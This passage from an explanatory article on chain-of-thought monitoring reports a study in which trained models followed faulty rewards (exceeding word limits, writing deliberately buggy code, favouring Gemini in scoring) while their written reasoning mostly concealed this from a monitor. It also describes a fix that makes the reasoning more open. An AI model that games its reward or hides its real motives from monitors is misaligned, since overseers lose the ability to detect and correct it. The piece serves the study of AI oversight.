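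On the first task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times that amount. On the coding task, the reasoning in some runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code", although there was no penalty for length. A more capable monitor helped somewhat on these two tasks but not on the scoring task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini.

The contradiction between prompt and reward was only part of the problem. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, one model's reasoning became easier to monitor, but the other two models' became harder. They attribute the low detection rate to models mostly discussing what is in the prompt, even as training teaches them to do something else.

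The proposed remedy therefore adds a description of the reward to the prompt during a second training run. Another model reads attempts from the first run, along with the rewards they earned, and suggests eight descriptions. The researchers keep the one that most improves an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They generate half of the new attempts with this description in the prompt but remove it when they update the model, so the model learns to mention the reward without being told about it.

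The monitor then flagged 85% of the cases. The reasoning included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor's ability to tell which reward a model had been trained on rose from 0.17 to 0.59 on a combined score that runs from 0 to 1 and also penalises false alarms.

The remedy made models more open but did little to stop them following the faulty reward. They did so 79% of the time on average, down from 87%, and most of the drop came from one model on the word-limit task. False alarms also became more common. On the scoring task, models trained with the correct reward learned to write that they should give equal scores regardless of quality, which the monitor often flagged as suspicious.

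### Disclosure and reliance

More open reasoning doesn't necessarily influence the answer more. Yan and Hewitt checked this by giving the trained models' reasoning to the original model, which had never learned to follow the faulty reward, and letting it write the output.

On the word-limit task, the original model exceeded the limit about equally often with reasoning from either training run. The reasoning from the second run openly stated the aim of exceeding the limit. The reasoning from the first run didn't, but it often listed many topics to cover, which helped to produce a long answer without revealing that aim.

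Openness mattered more on the coding task, where reasoning from the second run raised the rate of faulty solutions by 28 percentage points compared with reasoning from the first. The first run's reasoning was often too short to contain a plan. On the scoring task, both kinds of reasoning had a strong influence because they often ended with the scores, which the original model copied.

Disclosure means that the text tells a reader what led to the answer, while reliance means that the answer depends on the text. In the thyroid diagnoses, the answers depended on the written reasoning, but it almost never revealed that the patient's sex had influenced it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend separate tests for this reason. Researchers can test disclosure by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, and test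 reliance by withdrawing or corrupting the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. They can also reword the reasoning while keeping its apparent meaning. If accuracy drops, the original wording may have carried information that a reader would miss.

Google's figures measure whether a model discloses its shortcuts. A model that no longer mentions a shortcut may still need its reasoning to write the rest of the program, so a withdrawal test should count both the tasks it completes and the shortcuts it attempts. If the model completed fewer tasks without the text but attempted the same shortcuts, it would need the text for the work but not for deciding to cheat. If it also stopped attempting the shortcuts, they would depend on the text even though the text didn't mention them.

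A length penalty could also reduce disclosure, even if nobody penalises what the text says. At 0.0002 points per token, a model loses 0.004 points for a 20-token sentence admitting to a shortcut. If the sentence doesn't help the model earn its reward, training slightly favours removing it. Consistent with this concern, OpenAI has found that reasoning is easier to monitor when models think for longer. But that result compares different amounts of reasoning, and a model trained with a length penalty might drop repetition long before anything a supervisor needs.
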